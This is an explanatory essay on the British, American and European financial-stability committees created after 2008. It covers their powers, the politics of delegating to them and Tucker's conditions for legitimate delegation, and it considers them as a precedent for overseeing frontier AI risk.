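# Financial-stability committees as a precedent for delegating oversight of frontier AI risk

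## What are the financial-stability committees created after 2008?

Financial-stability committees are public bodies that monitor a financial system as a whole and try to prevent collapses that would damage the wider economy. Governments set up the best-known ones after the 2008 crisis, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and several states had to rescue large banks with public money. Britain has the Financial Policy Committee, which is part of the Bank of England. The United States has the Financial Stability Oversight Council, and the European Union has the European Systemic Risk Board. Most members of these committees are unelected central bankers and regulators.

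Legislators created these bodies by delegation, which means granting decision-making power to unelected officials. They had done this before, most visibly when they let central banks set interest rates. The timing was odd, though, because public confidence in central banks had begun to plummet around the time of the crisis, as *The symbolic politics of delegation* (Lombardi and Moschella, 2016) points out in its comparison of the three bodies.

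### How trouble spreads

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of a system spreads until the whole system stops working, causing serious harm outside it. A financial system works when it supplies a few basic services, which HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, lists in its *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026): payments, moving money from savers to borrowers, and insurance against risk.

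A loss in one place can threaten all of these. Suppose an investment fund holds £100 million of bonds, bought with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of borrowed money. The bonds lose 5 per cent of their value. The fund's own stake halves to £5 million but its debt does not change, and its lenders get nervous. To return to holding £10 of bonds for each £1 of its own money, the fund has to sell £45 million of bonds, nearly half of what it has left, quickly and at whatever price it can get. Economists call this a fire sale. It pushes the price down again, so every other holder of those bonds records a loss, and some of them have to sell too. Banks that have taken losses lend less, so even a builder who never owned a bond cannot renew a loan.

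The early links of such a chain appeared in 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, hedge funds (investment funds that often trade with borrowed money) were cutting their debts, which helped to push up interest rates on French government bonds. These rates rise when bond prices fall. The Bank based this on market intelligence, which is weaker evidence than trading data. It also found little spillover into other markets, including British government bonds, so the chain stopped well short of the builder.

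### Watching firms and watching the system

Before 2008, regulators relied mainly on microprudential supervision, which checks that each financial firm is sound on its own. A microprudential supervisor might well approve of the sale by the fund in the example, since it leaves the fund with less debt. The harm comes when many firms do the same sensible thing at once. Lombardi and Moschella trace this blind spot to the typical assumption in microprudential models that shocks come from outside, whereas much of the danger in finance comes from how firms react to each other. Macroprudential policy means rules and decisions meant to keep the financial system as a whole working through shocks.

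Some of the risk builds up over time. In a boom, banks lend more, house or share prices rise, and the higher prices make borrowers look safer, so banks lend more again. Lending standards slip, and banks come to rely on short-term funding from other financial firms, funding that can disappear in days. One remedy is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that authorities require banks to hold in good times and let them use in bad ones. Several European countries raised theirs in the year to March 2026 (European Systemic Risk Board, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

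Other risk comes from the links between firms and can exist without a boom. Firms owe each other money or hold the same assets, and some are so central to a market that their failure would drag others down. A rule that makes all banks safer in a boom may do little about a single company that handles half the market's trades.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks neither of the two kinds of policy makes sense separately. Tucker (2016), in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes*, treats both as parts of one effort to keep core financial services going. He cares more about distinguishing the harm done by a boom from the harm done by a collapse. A boom can waste investment and leave households with too much debt even if no bank fails. A collapse cuts off payments and credit, which Tucker thinks does more damage to society. He found that reformers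 up to 2016 had likewise worked overwhelmingly on making the system sturdier and had done much less about booms.

### The three bodies and their powers

The three committees have much the same job and very different means of doing it.

| | Financial Policy Committee (UK) | Financial Stability Oversight Council (US) | European Systemic Risk Board (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Financial Services Act 2012, which amended the Bank of England Act 1998; interim committee from February 2011, statutory since April 2013 | Dodd-Frank Act 2010 | Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 |
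| Members | 13: six Bank of England executives, five outside experts, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, one non-voting Treasury official | 15 (November 2025): ten with votes, namely the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal regulators and an insurance expert; five without | 37 with votes, 27 of them from national central banks or similar authorities; others without |
| Chair | Governor of the Bank of England | Treasury Secretary | President of the European Central Bank |
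| Powers | Recommend to anyone; direct the two main financial regulators, using approved tools | Recommend to regulators and Congress; designate firms for Federal Reserve supervision | Warn and recommend |
| Government's role | Finance minister appoints the outside experts and writes to the committee every year; Treasury official attends | Treasury Secretary sets the agenda and can block most major decisions | No member may hold a post in a member state's central government |

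Only the British committee can give regulators binding orders. It directs the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices markets and the treatment of customers, but it does not command banks itself. Both regulators must comply as soon as reasonably practicable. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, a direction may cover all regulated firms or a class of them but not a single named firm, and it may not set the method or the deadline. It must also use a type of measure that the Treasury has prescribed by order. Both Houses of Parliament normally have to approve that order first. In an emergency the Treasury can make the order before they vote, but it then lapses after 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks, unless they approve it.

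The short list of approved tools covers the capital that banks hold against particular kinds of lending, limits on banks' total borrowing relative to their capital, and limits on home loans, according to the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*. Beyond these tools, the committee mostly makes recommendations. It can make a recommendation to either regulator on a "comply or explain" basis, which requires the regulator to follow it or give public reasons for not doing so. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee* page gives the restriction on the share of risky mortgages in banks' lending as an example of a recommendation.

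The British committee comes fairly close to being an independent agency, meaning a public body insulated by law from day-to-day control by ministers or legislators. The state's chief auditor may examine how efficiently the Bank of England spends its money, but not the merits of the committee's policy decisions. Ministers can still influence the committee in several ways. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, picks its five outside members. In September 2025 Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, appointed the mathematician Stephen Blyth and reappointed Randall Kroszner (Bank of England, *Stephen Blyth appointed, and Randall Kroszner reappointed*, 2025). At least once a year the Treasury also sends a remit letter, a set of recommendations about the committee's work. The committee must itself comply or explain, answering each recommendation in writing with what it has done, what it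 means to do, or why it will not act.

The American council is much closer to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) describes it as "not a regulator". It brings together the heads of separate agencies. If the council finds a threat, it can recommend that the responsible agency act, or that Congress legislate where no agency has the power. An agency may decline if it explains why. The council used its formal procedure for recommendations to agencies once in its first 15 years, in 2012, on money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many savers treat like bank accounts.

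Its harder power is designation, which places a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision. Congress created this power because Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG had deepened the crisis, and none of them was an ordinary bank. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary, who therefore has a veto. The council has designated four companies, none of which still has that status. It can also designate payment and clearing systems for tighter risk standards, and eight have been on that list since 2012.

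Several of the council's member agencies are independent in their own work, and some have boards with members from both parties. But only the head of each agency votes on the council, and that person need not follow the board. The Treasury Secretary calls the meetings and in practice sets the agenda. The Congressional Research Service therefore suggests that a Treasury Secretary could use the council to impose a policy on agencies that would otherwise act independently. The council is a case of delegation, but it can hardly be called an independent agency.

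### The European board

The European Systemic Risk Board is the largest of the three and has the weakest formal powers. Its decision-making body, the General Board, includes the governors of the EU's national central banks, though a country can instead send someone from another authority if that authority leads on financial stability. The President and Vice-President of the European Central Bank also vote, as do a representative of the European Commission, the heads of the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, and four people from the ESRB's advisory committees. Christine Lagarde, the European Central Bank's President, chairs the General Board, and the Finnish central banker Olli Rehn is her first deputy, according to the ESRB's *General Board* page.

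The founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), bars members from taking instructions from any government or EU institution, and nobody on the General Board may work in the financial industry or hold a post in a member state's central government. These restrictions are stricter than those on the British or American body. The board can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot compel anyone to follow them. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast to adopt a recommendation or to make a warning public. Those who receive a recommendation, whether a government, a national regulator or the Commission, must report what they have done or justify doing nothing.

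The board can coordinate across borders. In May 2025 Austria told the board that it would require an extra capital buffer of 1 per cent against loans to Austrian construction and property companies. On its own, the rule would have applied only to banks under Austrian supervision, and lenders from elsewhere could have undercut them. The board recommended that other countries apply the same buffer to their own banks' Austrian lending. It has also issued 18 warnings to individual countries about housing. In September 2025 it urged the Commission not to treat stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value against a currency) as lawful when companies inside and outside the EU issue them jointly, or else to build safeguards against the risks.

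Compliance with the ESRB's recommendations is harder to establish. The board's annual report describes a high level of compliance. Its teams completed three assessments between April 2025 and March 2026 and graded most addressees fully or largely compliant. These grades are weak evidence because the assessors come from the board's own member institutions, and the bodies they graded included the European Commission and the EU's three supervisory agencies, all of which have seats on the board. The assessors also graded one plan for responding to cyberattacks "largely compliant" while raising concerns about resources and whether the plan would be ready in time.

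In June 2025 the board agreed to assess risks across the whole financial system instead of sector by sector. It also agreed to build a system-wide stress test, which simulates how firms' finances would fare in a specified severe downturn.

Tucker judged in 2016 that neither the United States nor the EU had an authority clearly responsible for keeping the financial system stable, and that Britain, "for better or worse", had given that job to the Bank of England. He had been a senior official there, so one might discount his view somewhat, but the legal powers support it and have not changed much since.

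### Why people who worry about AI look at these bodies

All three bodies guard against rare events, so outsiders cannot readily see whether they are succeeding, a problem known as low observability. Ten years without a banking collapse might be due to the committee's work or to luck.

Regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, poses a similar problem, which is why people who fear AI catastrophes have taken an interest in financial-stability committees. The disasters they fear are rare or have never happened, so a year without one is little evidence of safety. Safety is about as hard to define in a statute as financial stability. Any serious limit on building or releasing models would cost some companies and their customers a great deal and might enrich their rivals, much as a limit on mortgages prevents some families from buying homes while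 others still can. In finance, legislatures gave unelected officials a job with all of these difficulties, and there is now more than a decade of experience to examine.

The committees have meanwhile begun to examine AI themselves. In November 2026 the Bank of England reported that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), whether they act alone or in groups. The European board's scientific advisers published a report on AI and systemic risk in December 2025, three months after the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote speech at the board's annual conference. The committees are concerned with what AI could do to markets, payments and banks. The American council's mandate expressly includes dangers that arise outside finance, but only if they threaten financial stability, so it would not cover an AI accident that left the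 financial system unharmed.

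## Why did politicians hand the task to unelected bodies?

Some ministers and legislators wanted to keep the job of preventing financial collapses for themselves. Political scientists usually explain delegation in one of two ways. The functional explanation is that politicians expect practical benefits from it, such as expert knowledge or protection against their own short-term interests. The ideational explanation is that experts come to agree on how to handle a problem and politicians adopt their view. Lombardi and Moschella read the debates and official papers behind the three committees and concluded that both explanations leave out a symbolic motive, which was to show the public that somebody was now responsible for the stability of the whole financial system.

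### Why a boom is hard to stop

The functional explanation starts from the fact that a boom pleases nearly everybody while it lasts. When house prices have risen for five years, for example, homeowners feel richer and spend more. Buyers can get bigger loans, since banks lend partly on the value of the house. Banks make good profits and few of their customers default. The finance minister collects more tax without raising any rate and goes into the next election with a growing economy. A cap on mortgages would hurt people who know they would lose from it, including buyers who would not get a loan, builders, estate agents and banks. It would help the people who would otherwise lose their jobs in a crash, but they can't know in advance that they are among them, and the crash may never come.

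A minister's short term in office also weakens the incentive to act. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country has a 4 per cent chance of a banking crisis each year, and that a mortgage cap would cut this to 3 per cent while stopping 50,000 families a year from buying a home. Over twenty-five years, the cap lowers the chance of at least one crisis from about 64 per cent to 53 per cent, which may be well worth the lost purchases. Over a four-year term, it lowers the chance from about 15 per cent to 11.5 per cent. The cap therefore prevents a crisis in only about 4 terms out of 100, but gives 200,000 families a grievance in every term.

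People also see the least danger when the danger is greatest. In *Political Economy and the Paradoxes of Macroprudential Regulation* (2017), the political economist Andrew Baker blames this partly on banks' risk models, which show less risk when prices rise. He quotes Claudio Borio, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks: "there is no ready-made constituency against the inebriating feeling of growing rich". Financial firms also lobby against any rule that cuts their profits.

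After a financial crash, a minister may sincerely promise to restrain the next boom. But the time to act comes years later, when restraint would lose votes and most people have stopped worrying. This temptation to abandon a sound long-term policy for short-term gain is called the commitment problem. Delegation is supposed to solve it by giving the decision to people who do not face an election. Many governments had already let central banks set interest rates for the same reason.

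Baker doubts that the arrangement for interest rates transfers so easily to financial stability. Under inflation targeting, a central bank had one main instrument and one number to hit, and anyone could see when it missed. The policy also had natural supporters, because inflation erodes the savings of the rich and hurts the poor, who spend most of their income on basics. A financial-stability committee limits what people can borrow today in return for a benefit they may never notice.

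The evidence on whether politicians hold back more than officials do is mixed. At the European Central Bank, Durante, Milone and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Borrower-Based Measures in the EU*, start from the suspicion that authorities close to the election cycle avoid mortgage limits or set them loosely. Edge and Liang (2022), in *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, found that countries were more likely to raise the buffer if they had a strong committee, meaning one with its own tools and a voting procedure. That supports delegating the job properly. But in an earlier version, Edge and Liang (2020) also found that countries were especially likely to use the buffer when the committee or the finance ministry set it directly. A finance ministry is about as close to elections as an authority can get, so the commitment problem should make it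 less likely to use the buffer. Edge and Liang suggest that a ministry or committee with this power has to build its own regular analysis of the risks, and so gains a say over what happens. The finding covers only the first few years of a new tool, but it suggests that elected politicians may not be the whole problem.

Politicians themselves relied more on the argument from expertise. In June 2010 the new Chancellor, George Osborne, told City bankers why he was creating the Financial Policy Committee (*Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rt Hon George Osborne MP*). He argued that only independent central banks had the economic understanding, authority and knowledge to make the judgments required. He added that a central bank may have to lend to a failing bank in an emergency, so it ought to know that bank well beforehand. When he mentioned "the temptations of the political cycle",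 he was talking about budget forecasts, which he had just handed to a separate independent body. His party had made some use of the commitment argument a year earlier when, as Lombardi and Moschella note, it compared independence in this field with independence over interest rates.

### Experts with a plan ready

The functional explanation does not account for why governments adopted this particular policy so suddenly. Before 2008 most regulators assumed that markets priced risk correctly if they had enough information, in which case nobody would need a committee to watch the whole system. Adair Turner, who chaired the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, later said that this belief had become part of the agency's "institutional DNA".

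Baker describes a small circle of economists in and around the central banks who disagreed. Members of an international committee of bank supervisors had used the word "macroprudential" informally as early as 1979, and the BIS built a research programme on it after the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. Alan Greenspan, who ran the Federal Reserve, showed little interest, and sympathisers at the Bank of England kept their research mostly in-house. When the crash discredited the old belief, this circle had an alternative ready, and its members already had access to the people advising governments. They produced a run of reports calling for system-wide regulation. One of the pioneers dates the breakthrough to a March 2009 report from a G20 working group chaired by deputy governors of the Canadian and Indian central banks.

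Baker calls this an "insiders' coup d'état" and notes that the insiders benefited, since central banks gained new powers. The BIS's *Macroprudential frameworks* says the term "macroprudential" went from near obscurity to "rock-star status" almost overnight, and warns against relying on macroprudential policy alone to tame booms.

Baker explains the timing and the shared vocabulary convincingly, but he is less convincing on the differences between countries. He thinks American officials never quite accepted that markets produce their own instability, so they concentrated on whether individual firms could survive a shock. British officials had closer ties to the early theorists and a larger financial sector, and they gave more weight to taming booms. This may partly explain why the British committee received real tools. Central bankers were quick to recommend themselves for the job of taming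 booms, but a government could accept that booms needed taming without giving the job to unelected people.

### Putting someone in charge

In all three places, Lombardi and Moschella found that politicians repeatedly complained that nobody had been responsible for the system as a whole. At a November 2009 hearing, published as the Joint Economic Committee's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2009), then US Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner said the country had too many agencies and still had large gaps "without anyone in charge or accountable". Osborne told the bankers that when the crunch came "no one knew who was in charge". The next day, according to Hansard's *Thursday 17th June 2010* (2010), part of the official record of Parliament, the Treasury minister Mark Hoban presented the plan to the House of Commons and promised that "never again can someone ask who is in charge and get no answer".

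Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative MP, argued that only the Chancellor had the moral authority to put public money at risk, and asked Hoban whether the Chancellor could therefore take over as the committee's chairman in a crisis. Hoban did not promise this, but he agreed that the Chancellor would ultimately be in charge then. The Bank would therefore be in charge of preventing a crisis, and the Chancellor would take over if one cost the public money. Michael Meacher, a Labour MP, accused the government of "merely shifting around the institutional infrastructure" and leaving bonuses and lax regulation alone.

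Labour had already proposed another way to put someone in charge. Since 1997 Britain had divided responsibility between the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA, an arrangement known as the tripartite system. HM Treasury's *Reforming financial markets* (2009), published that July, proposed keeping this system and adding a Council for Financial Stability, which the Chancellor would chair and which would publish minutes every quarter. The Bank and the FSA would have kept all their existing responsibilities. Labour ministers thought it premature to decide who should control new tools, such as extra capital requirements in good years, before anyone knew what the tools would be. They also replied, fairly, to opponents who blamed the structure that no country's way of organising regulation had fully protected it from the crisis.

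Labour's plan shows a weakness in the symbolic explanation. The Labour government also wanted to show that it had closed the gap, but it proposed a body chaired by an elected minister. The wish to have someone visibly in charge can explain why governments set up new bodies after the crisis, but not why they put central bankers in charge of one. To explain that, we still need Osborne's argument about expertise, the commitment problem, or the influence of the experts.

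In the United States, anger at the central bank got in the way of the same wish. In March 2008 the Treasury had suggested making the Federal Reserve the country's "market stability regulator". In early 2009 Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, still thought a single responsible body might have prevented some past crises. But the Federal Reserve had used its emergency powers on an unprecedented scale, and the public was furious that the rescued insurer AIG had paid bonuses to its staff. In February 2009 Barney Frank, a leading Democrat on financial reform, said it was not healthy in a democracy for the Federal Reserve to have so much power with so few restrictions. By October the Republican congressman Scott Garrett saw a "universal distaste" on the Senate Banking Committee for giving it the new role. Congress instead created a council under the Treasury Secretary. It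 also gave the Federal Reserve more authority over the largest firms, and Lombardi and Moschella think the council helped make this less conspicuous.

Opinion polls gave little sign that the Bank of England would fare so much better than the Federal Reserve. In July 2009 the Federal Reserve's net approval was 8 per cent, while the Bank's had fallen from 34 per cent in 2007 to 14 per cent. The Bank fared better because British politicians mostly blamed the FSA, and because it had carried out its rescues jointly with the Treasury and with Parliament's support.

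### Taking credit or shifting blame

Politicians may put a central bank in charge to take credit for a reform, or to have someone to blame later. Scholars of delegation have long recognized the second motive and count it among the practical benefits in the functional explanation. Legislators hand an unpopular decision to an agency, and the agency takes the blame. Lombardi and Moschella argue that the politicians they studied instead wanted public credit for filling the gap.

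Hungin and James (2019), in *Central Bank Reform and the Politics of Blame Avoidance in the UK*, interpret the same British reforms as blame avoidance. In their account, the two main parties tried to escape blame for the crisis by proposing rival reorganisations of the regulators. They say the Bank of England then worked to reshape the plans to limit future damage to its own reputation, pushing for full control of the new system-wide powers and for subordinate agencies to supervise individual firms. Hungin and James think this arguably made the resulting design worse.

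The two accounts are easier to reconcile once blame for the last crisis is separated from blame for the next unpopular decision. Osborne blamed his opponents for the crisis. Hansard's *Wednesday 16th June 2010* (2010) records him telling MPs that the tripartite system had "failed spectacularly" and that Gordon Brown had created it without consulting anyone. A politician can say this and still want the credit for whatever comes next. Speeches cannot show whether ministers also hoped that the committee would take the blame for refusing people mortgages, because a minister seeking credit and a minister avoiding blame would give the same speech.

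The committee's design is better evidence. A government looking for a scapegoat would grant broad powers once and then keep its distance. The British government kept a Treasury official at the committee's meetings and a say over its tools, so ministers cannot easily deny responsibility when families complain about a limit on home loans. This favours Lombardi and Moschella, though not conclusively, since ministers might have kept these controls simply because they did not trust the Bank with so much power. Cabinet papers showing what ministers feared in private would be stronger evidence, as would a careful record of how they talked about the committee after its first unpopular decision.

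Edge and Liang tried to infer motives from the powers that governments granted. In their view, the strongest committees fit the functional explanation, but most countries created weak ones for symbolic reasons. The inference is reasonable, but legislatures also produce weak bodies through compromise or under pressure. The political economist Geoffrey Underhill argues that the financial industry had the power to weaken the new policy, and the slides for ODI's *Book Launch Taming the Cycles of Finance* list this reading beside the others.

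Lombardi and Moschella do not claim that their argument explains the design of the three bodies, and for that they turn to the politics of each jurisdiction. In Britain, a coalition with a majority in the House of Commons could pass a plan that the Conservatives had written in opposition, with little need to bargain. In the EU, member states guarded their own supervisors, and EU law allows the Union to act only where it can do better than its members. EU officials also considered giving the job to the European Central Bank together with the national central banks, but rejected the idea because it would concentrate too much power.

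### Responsibility without power

Geithner told Congress that the reform should be judged by whether responsibility was "matched with clearly defined authority". In the same testimony he said that he wanted a council for coordination, but that a council or committee must not supervise firms or write rules. His complaint that nobody was in charge was therefore partly an argument against putting a committee in charge. Two months earlier he had spoken more favorably of the council, describing it as a central place for people to go when they saw the system failing.

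The American council falls short of his standard, except in its power of designation, because agencies can decline its recommendations. The European board falls further short. An official who had followed the negotiations told Lombardi and Moschella in 2014 that governments had delegated no binding powers to the board, and that its only true power was to collect data.

This weakens the case for the two bodies' legitimacy. Voters cannot remove their members, so the founders offered voters clarity about whom to hold responsible instead. But it makes little sense to hold people responsible for something they had no power to prevent. Suppose a crash began in a market whose regulator had ignored the council's advice. The council could truthfully say that it had given the advice, and the regulator could say that the whole system was not its job. This is close to the situation the founders promised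 to end. Legislators could easily repeat it with frontier AI, because they can name a responsible body quickly and with little effort, but to give it power they have to fight companies and existing agencies.

Britain came much closer to giving its committee powers that matched its responsibilities, which raised a different objection. Baker argues that trying to take these decisions out of politics has the reverse effect, because the more say a central bank has over who can borrow, the more people will treat it as a political body. Members of both Houses who examined the draft law in 2011 had a similar worry and recommended closer oversight by the Treasury and Parliament. Osborne stressed in reply that Parliament would have to approve any powers the committee received. This gave elected politicians a check on the committee, and also a way to hold back a tool that would be unpopular in a boom.

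## When is it legitimate to delegate a risk like this?

The founders of the three committees had practical and political reasons for delegating, but those reasons do not show that unelected people ought to hold the power. Voters can dismiss a government and still trust the system that produced it, but they cannot dismiss a central banker. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Tucker (2018) warns that when unelected officials fail, as all officials sometimes do, people may slowly lose trust in government itself. He therefore wants legislators to decide in advance which powers they may delegate and on what terms.

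Tucker is not satisfied with Osborne's main argument for delegation, expertise, because experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a minister. The commitment problem is a better reason, because a minister who has read the advice and agrees with it may still let a boom continue. But Tucker points out that most of government has trouble keeping its promises, so a legislature could use that reason alone to delegate nearly everything it does.

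### Conditions for delegating

In his 2016 essay, Tucker sets four conditions for giving a task to an independent agency:

1. Society has broadly settled preferences about it.
2. Legislators can state the objective reasonably clearly.
3. Delegation would do a good deal to solve a commitment problem.
4. The officials would not have to make first-order distributional choices, meaning decisions whose main substance is who gains and who loses.

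Elected legislators judge whether a task meets the conditions, after as full a public debate as they can manage. Setting taxes clearly fails the fourth condition.

The 2018 book has a longer list, reprinted in the economics blog Money and Banking's post *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*. It adds that the agency's tools should be expected to work, that outside experts should be able to check its performance, that the legislature should be capable of overseeing it, and that society must be able to give officials esteem. Tucker needs this last condition to explain why unelected officials would keep a promise that politicians would break. *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker, 2020) suggests that they keep it because they want the respect of the public and of other experts more than they want popularity or a good next job. Respect can only motivate them this way if outsiders can tell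 whether they kept the promise, which is difficult when the promise is to prevent something rare.

### Designing the agency

Five further precepts concern how to delegate. Legislators should set the agency's purpose, objectives and powers. They should also set most of its procedures. For Tucker, this means a committee whose members have one vote each and serve long, staggered terms, with no single politician controlling appointments. The British Chancellor's power to pick the five outside members of the Financial Policy Committee is in tension with the last condition, although the five are a minority. The agency itself should publish the principles it will follow in using its discretion.

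The fourth precept is transparency, so that legislators can see whether the agency is doing its job well and voters can see whether legislators gave it the right job. Finally, the law should say beforehand what happens in an emergency if the agency has reached the limit of its powers but could still do more. In the book's version, only elected politicians may extend those powers, and the agency should try to consult them before using an existing power in a way no legislator had imagined. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done so.

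Tucker has a separate rule for agencies with several missions, such as a central bank that controls inflation and also guards financial stability. A legislature should combine missions only if they are closely connected, and should give each one its own committee, most of whose members sit on no other. Otherwise officials will put their effort into whichever job the public notices most. Ben Broadbent, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly argued in *Monetary and Macroprudential Policies* (2018) that a single committee would attend too much to inflation and growth, where anyone can check the results, and too little to financial stability. Because separate committees may fail to share information, Tucker wants them to have some members in common and praises Britain for housing them in one institution.

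### The easy case

Inflation control meets the four conditions about as well as any policy could. Most economists believe that a country cannot achieve lasting growth by accepting higher inflation, so putting low inflation first sacrifices little in the long run and gives voters little to disagree about. The objective is one number that anyone can check, such as inflation of 2 per cent a year. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election. Higher interest rates favour savers over borrowers, but the central bank is not choosing between the two groups, and a later rate cut has the opposite effect.

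Even this case is disputed. In 2017 the economist Larry Summers told Tucker that the argument had lost force, because inflation was now too low and central banks were making decisions about credit that looked more like ordinary politics. Tucker replied that elected politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates annoy voters with savings. He also argues on constitutional grounds that the government is the last body that should control the printing of money, because it could then pay its bills without asking the legislature for taxes.

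The constitutional argument for central bank independence does not obviously extend to financial-stability committees. Tucker connects the two through emergency lending. A central bank that may have to rescue banks needs to know how sound they are and to influence how safely they operate. That is a good reason to give the central bank a say, but it does not show that the central bank should decide how much safety a country wants.

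### Financial stability under the same conditions

Hardly anybody wants a banking crisis, and Money and Banking counts financial resilience among Americans' enduring preferences. It is much less clear how much people would give up to avoid one. Tucker (2015) points out in *Microprudential versus Macroprudential Supervision* that nobody knows whether a much safer financial system would make a country poorer in the long run. Legislatures could have banned banks from financing themselves with short-term debt but have not, so they evidently accept some risk of a crisis. Dimitri Demekas, an economist at the London School of Economics, thinks that society's tolerance for this risk is poorly defined and likely to change. An agency that weighs future safety against present costs will therefore "inevitably be seen as imposing its own preferences on society" (Demekas, in *Building an Effective Financial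 Stability Policy Framework*).

The condition of a clear objective is harder to meet. Official definitions describe financial stability as the absence of serious disruption, but nobody can directly observe how likely a disruption is, and estimates of systemic risk come from models that may be wrong. Economists also disagree on whether competition between banks makes a crisis more likely. Barwell (2017), in *Building on Incomplete Foundations*, argued that policy in this field lacks both a reliable model of the system and a proper description of what the policymaker is trying to achieve. Economists write such a description as a loss function, a formula that scores each possible outcome by how bad it is for society.

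A made-up example shows why a committee would need both a model and a loss function. Suppose a crisis costs a fifth of a year's national income, and a new capital rule costs 0.1 per cent of national income every year because it makes loans more expensive. If the rule cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point, it saves 0.2 per cent of income a year on average and is worth having. If it cuts the chance by a quarter of a point, it saves only 0.05 per cent and is not worth having. The committee would need a good model to know which of these is true. But some societies dread crises so much that they would pay for the rule even if it had the smaller effect, and the committee could learn whether it serves such a society only from a loss function. Barwell (2021), in *No model and no loss function is not a recipe for good macroprudential policy*, adds that without a loss function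 policymakers cannot tell whether they are making matters better or worse.

Almost everyone agrees that the third condition, a commitment problem, holds, including Demekas, who is sceptical about much else. But this condition depends on the previous one because, as Tucker puts it, committing to something vague "is hardly commitment at all". Officials with an undefined goal can ease off in a boom as quietly as a minister could, and nobody can show that they broke their word.

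Whether delegation meets the distributional condition depends on the tool. Tucker objects to officials making distributional choices, but not to policies that have distributional effects, since legislators can foresee and accept those effects when they delegate. He would leave the structure of the banking industry to elected politicians, as the United States did in the 1930s when Congress separated ordinary banking from securities trading. After the crisis, the Bank of England similarly pressed for legislation to settle as much as possible of the rules that make big banks wall off their retail business. It is much easier to entrust officials with requiring extra capital from all banks than with banning certain mortgages. Demekas is stricter and judges that financial-stability policy fails the condition because many of its tools have large effects on who gets what.

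Demekas concludes that financial stability meets only one of his four conditions for delegation, the existence of a commitment problem. The conditions come from the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini and are almost the same as Tucker's. Demekas and Tucker reach different conclusions mainly because Demekas tests the broad task that governments adopted, while Tucker redefines the task so that it can meet the conditions.

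### A shared pasture

Tucker starts by distinguishing price stability from financial resilience. Price stability is a public good, since one person's benefit from it leaves no less for others. Resilience, a financial system's capacity to absorb losses and keep working, is more like a shared pasture that herders can ruin together by overgrazing. Banks and funds produce resilience by limiting the risks they take. But once lenders believe the system is safe, they lend cheaply, and any one firm can profit by quietly taking more risk than its lenders realise. If its rivals are careful, it can rely on their caution, and if they are reckless, it has little reason to hold back.

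This problem stayed hidden for a long time. Tucker thinks the financial system's resilience was nearly exhausted by 2007, which is why losses in the relatively small American market for subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit, could set off a worldwide crisis. Most pollution is easier to see and usually doesn't harm the polluter, whereas banks damage the system they rely on as well as people who had no part in it.

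The usual economic remedies for harm to outsiders do not work well here. A legal right to compensation is worthless after a collapse, when the banks that owe the money are bankrupt and the whole country is poorer. A tax on risky borrowing might help, but officials would struggle to set the right rate and firms would disguise what they were doing. Rules that restrict banks invite the same evasion, because somebody will do the business of a bank under another name.

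Tucker therefore relies less on detailed rulebooks than on supervisors who look for hidden risks and judge whether a firm's managers are prudent. This is a sensible response to evasion, but it worsens the legitimacy problem by giving unelected people more discretion over particular companies, so he needs a clear goal that limits how they use it.

### Keeping services going

He gets one by narrowing the agency's job to keeping payments, credit and insurance available through severe shocks. The agency would not try to manage booms, because he considers collapse the greater harm. Few people would say that the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s, when investors overpaid for shares in internet companies, did as much damage as the crisis of 2007–09.

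An agency that tried to manage booms would also find it hard to learn from its mistakes. If a central bank sets interest rates too low, wages and prices eventually rise, and it can correct itself. Financial-stability officials have no comparable signal, and they cannot be sure whether their tools will tighten or loosen credit. If the agency unexpectedly demands more capital, lenders may suspect that it has seen something alarming in the banks' books and cut credit sharply. If lenders had already spotted the danger, the same announcement may reassure them, and credit may become easier to get.

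This fix leaves a gap, because households can borrow so much that the economy stays weak for years without any threat to the banks. Tucker assigns this problem to elected governments, perhaps with public advice from the agency, and admits that debate about what powers they would need has hardly begun. He also warns that a government that delegates financial stability may wrongly assume it has dealt with booms.

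### A standard that politicians approve

The narrower job allows Tucker to propose a resilience standard, which states how severe a shock the system must be able to absorb while still providing its services. The standard depends on society's tolerance for crises, how losses spread through the system, and how large the initial losses could be. The last two are questions for research, but tolerance for crises is a matter of what people want, so Tucker insists that elected politicians must choose the standard or at least approve it.

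Suppose, again with invented numbers, that politicians will accept a breakdown of core services once in a hundred years. Economists estimate that the worst downturn in a century would cost banks 6 per cent of their assets in bad loans, and that fire sales and the failure of other firms would cost another 2 per cent. Banks then need enough capital to lose 8 per cent and still be fit to lend. If a boom raises the likely loan losses to, say, 8 per cent, the agency raises the capital requirement to 10 per cent to keep to the standard the politicians set. Tucker defines macroprudential policy as this kind of adjustment.

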